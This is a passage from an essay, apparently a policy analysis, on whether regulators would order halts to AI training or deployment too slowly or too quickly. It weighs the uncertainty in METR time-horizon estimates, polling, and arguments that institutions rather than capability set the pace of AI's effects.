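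Estimates of a model's time horizon are much less certain than estimates of how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would put growth over 180 days between about 2.6 and 3.2 times. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far more than the 31% growth expected in 47 days. A regulator might be fairly sure that models were improving at this rate and still be unable to tell whether a particular model was past a limit of, say, ten hours.

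Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relation between length and difficulty was more regular outside the range of two to 30 minutes, so this objection is weaker for the example, which starts at eight hours. But METR warned in May that its older set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the example passes that point after 120 days.

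More importantly, a time horizon doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, which is what a regulator has to judge. It measures capability on self-contained tasks, most of which have answers a computer can check. Even on these tasks, performance can vary widely at similar lengths. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third. A more capable model may be less dangerous than its predecessor if it has better safeguards, or if defenders get it first. Conversely, a small gain in hacking ability may greatly increase the danger if it lets a model finish an attack that it could previously only start.

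The reactor example also fits orders against released models better than orders against training programmes. A released model does not become more capable while the regulator waits, although its users may find new ways to use it. Delay therefore adds risk roughly in proportion to its length, as it did with the reactor. Delay over a training programme is worse if each new model is riskier than the last. Suppose the danger per day grew exactly in step with the time horizon, which nobody has shown. Waiting 47 days would then carry as much risk as 54 days at the starting level, and waiting 180 days as much as 316. On these assumptions, growth adds little risk to a short delay but makes a long one much riskier than it appears at the start.

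### The case for expecting delay

In the two earlier cases where officials decided slowly, they relied on an estimate of the chance of an accident while the operator promised a repair. A regulator warned about AI training would probably face the same situation. The evidence would consist of test scores, staff surveys and disputed projections, and the company could offer a new safeguard, more monitoring or a short postponement. Even if each offer were worthwhile, an official could accept several in turn without ever deciding whether the training should continue.

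Uncertainty about where the technology is heading makes it easier for a regulator to hesitate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read METR's November assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He thought that the companies could be stopped but that time was running out. Two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with extrapolations from METR's plot. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

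Naam's comparison is a useful warning against treating benchmark results as descriptions of ordinary work. It does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned how fast test scores were rising and also relied on other evidence. But a developer that wanted to avoid an order could quote Naam, while a worried employee of the regulator could quote Mowshowitz. An official without independent measurements would have little basis for choosing between them and would find it easier to do nothing.

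If this account is right, the first order to halt training will come after an incident that outsiders can see. Until then, officials will accept commitments from developers and restrict who can use a model instead of limiting what the company builds next. Each time a developer answers a concern with a promise, officials will need a new reason to act. An order that halted a favoured company's training before anyone was hurt, based only on internal evidence, would be strong evidence against this account.

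### The case for expecting quick orders, or hasty ones

The Commerce Department took about a day to act in June, even though stopping was expensive for one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Officials in security agencies have strong reasons to act early, since they would take the blame for an attack but lose little from a false alarm. They also work largely in secret, so the public may never learn how weak a warning was.

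Public opinion may push in the same direction. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had both come out against data centres, and inferred from the bill that Sanders sees an audience for much tougher policy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presents the companies' owners as oligarchs, which suggests the sponsors expect voters to care little about the companies' losses.

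Opinion polls are weak evidence of whether a regulator would order a shutdown. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not want to lose a service they use every day, and a small industry with strong interests often prevails over a broad majority that cares only mildly. The White House signed its voluntary accord a little over a week before the AP-NORC poll appeared. Polls would probably matter more after a serious incident, when an official could expect the public to support a shutdown order and ask why it had not come sooner.

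If this second account is right, regulators will issue orders quickly whenever they receive a concrete warning about hacking, weapons or foreign access. The orders would be broad, give few reasons and sometimes end within weeks, as the June order did. Companies that officials already distrusted would receive them more often. Evidence that regulators routinely received such warnings and quietly let the models stay online would weaken the account, but such records seldom become public.

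The two accounts can both be right because they concern different hazards. Existing powers cover the release of a model, and misuse by outsiders leaves victims and other witnesses. No American official has an express power to stop a danger that arises in training, and the company holds most of the evidence of it. On present evidence, a government is more likely to act too quickly against misuse and too slowly against dangers that arise in training.

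### Whether institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the timing of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

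For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised by the results on open-ended tasks and thought much more work was needed to understand them. If research depends heavily on the judgment such tasks require, AI will speed it up less than the time horizon suggests.

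On this view, a delay of 47 days over a new model would usually matter less than the table suggests, because companies, criminals and governments also need time to learn how to use it. Harm would grow more with adoption than with each release, which would give regulators some warning. The argument is weakest for hazards that need hardly any adoption. A group of agents can break into another company's computers, and a developer that already uses its models for research can use a new one, without waiting for the wider economy to change.

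Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-protected computer networks, for example, would reduce the harm from a hazard that a regulator missed or acted on late. But regulators may adapt as slowly as other institutions. In 2001 the NRC still had no specific guidance on when to close a plant, 14 years after GAO had reported the gap, and it issued some only after the hole at Davis-Besse was found. If the time horizon kept doubling every 120 days, an AI regulator that took even a tenth of those 14 years to write its criteria would be writing them for models about four doublings out of date.
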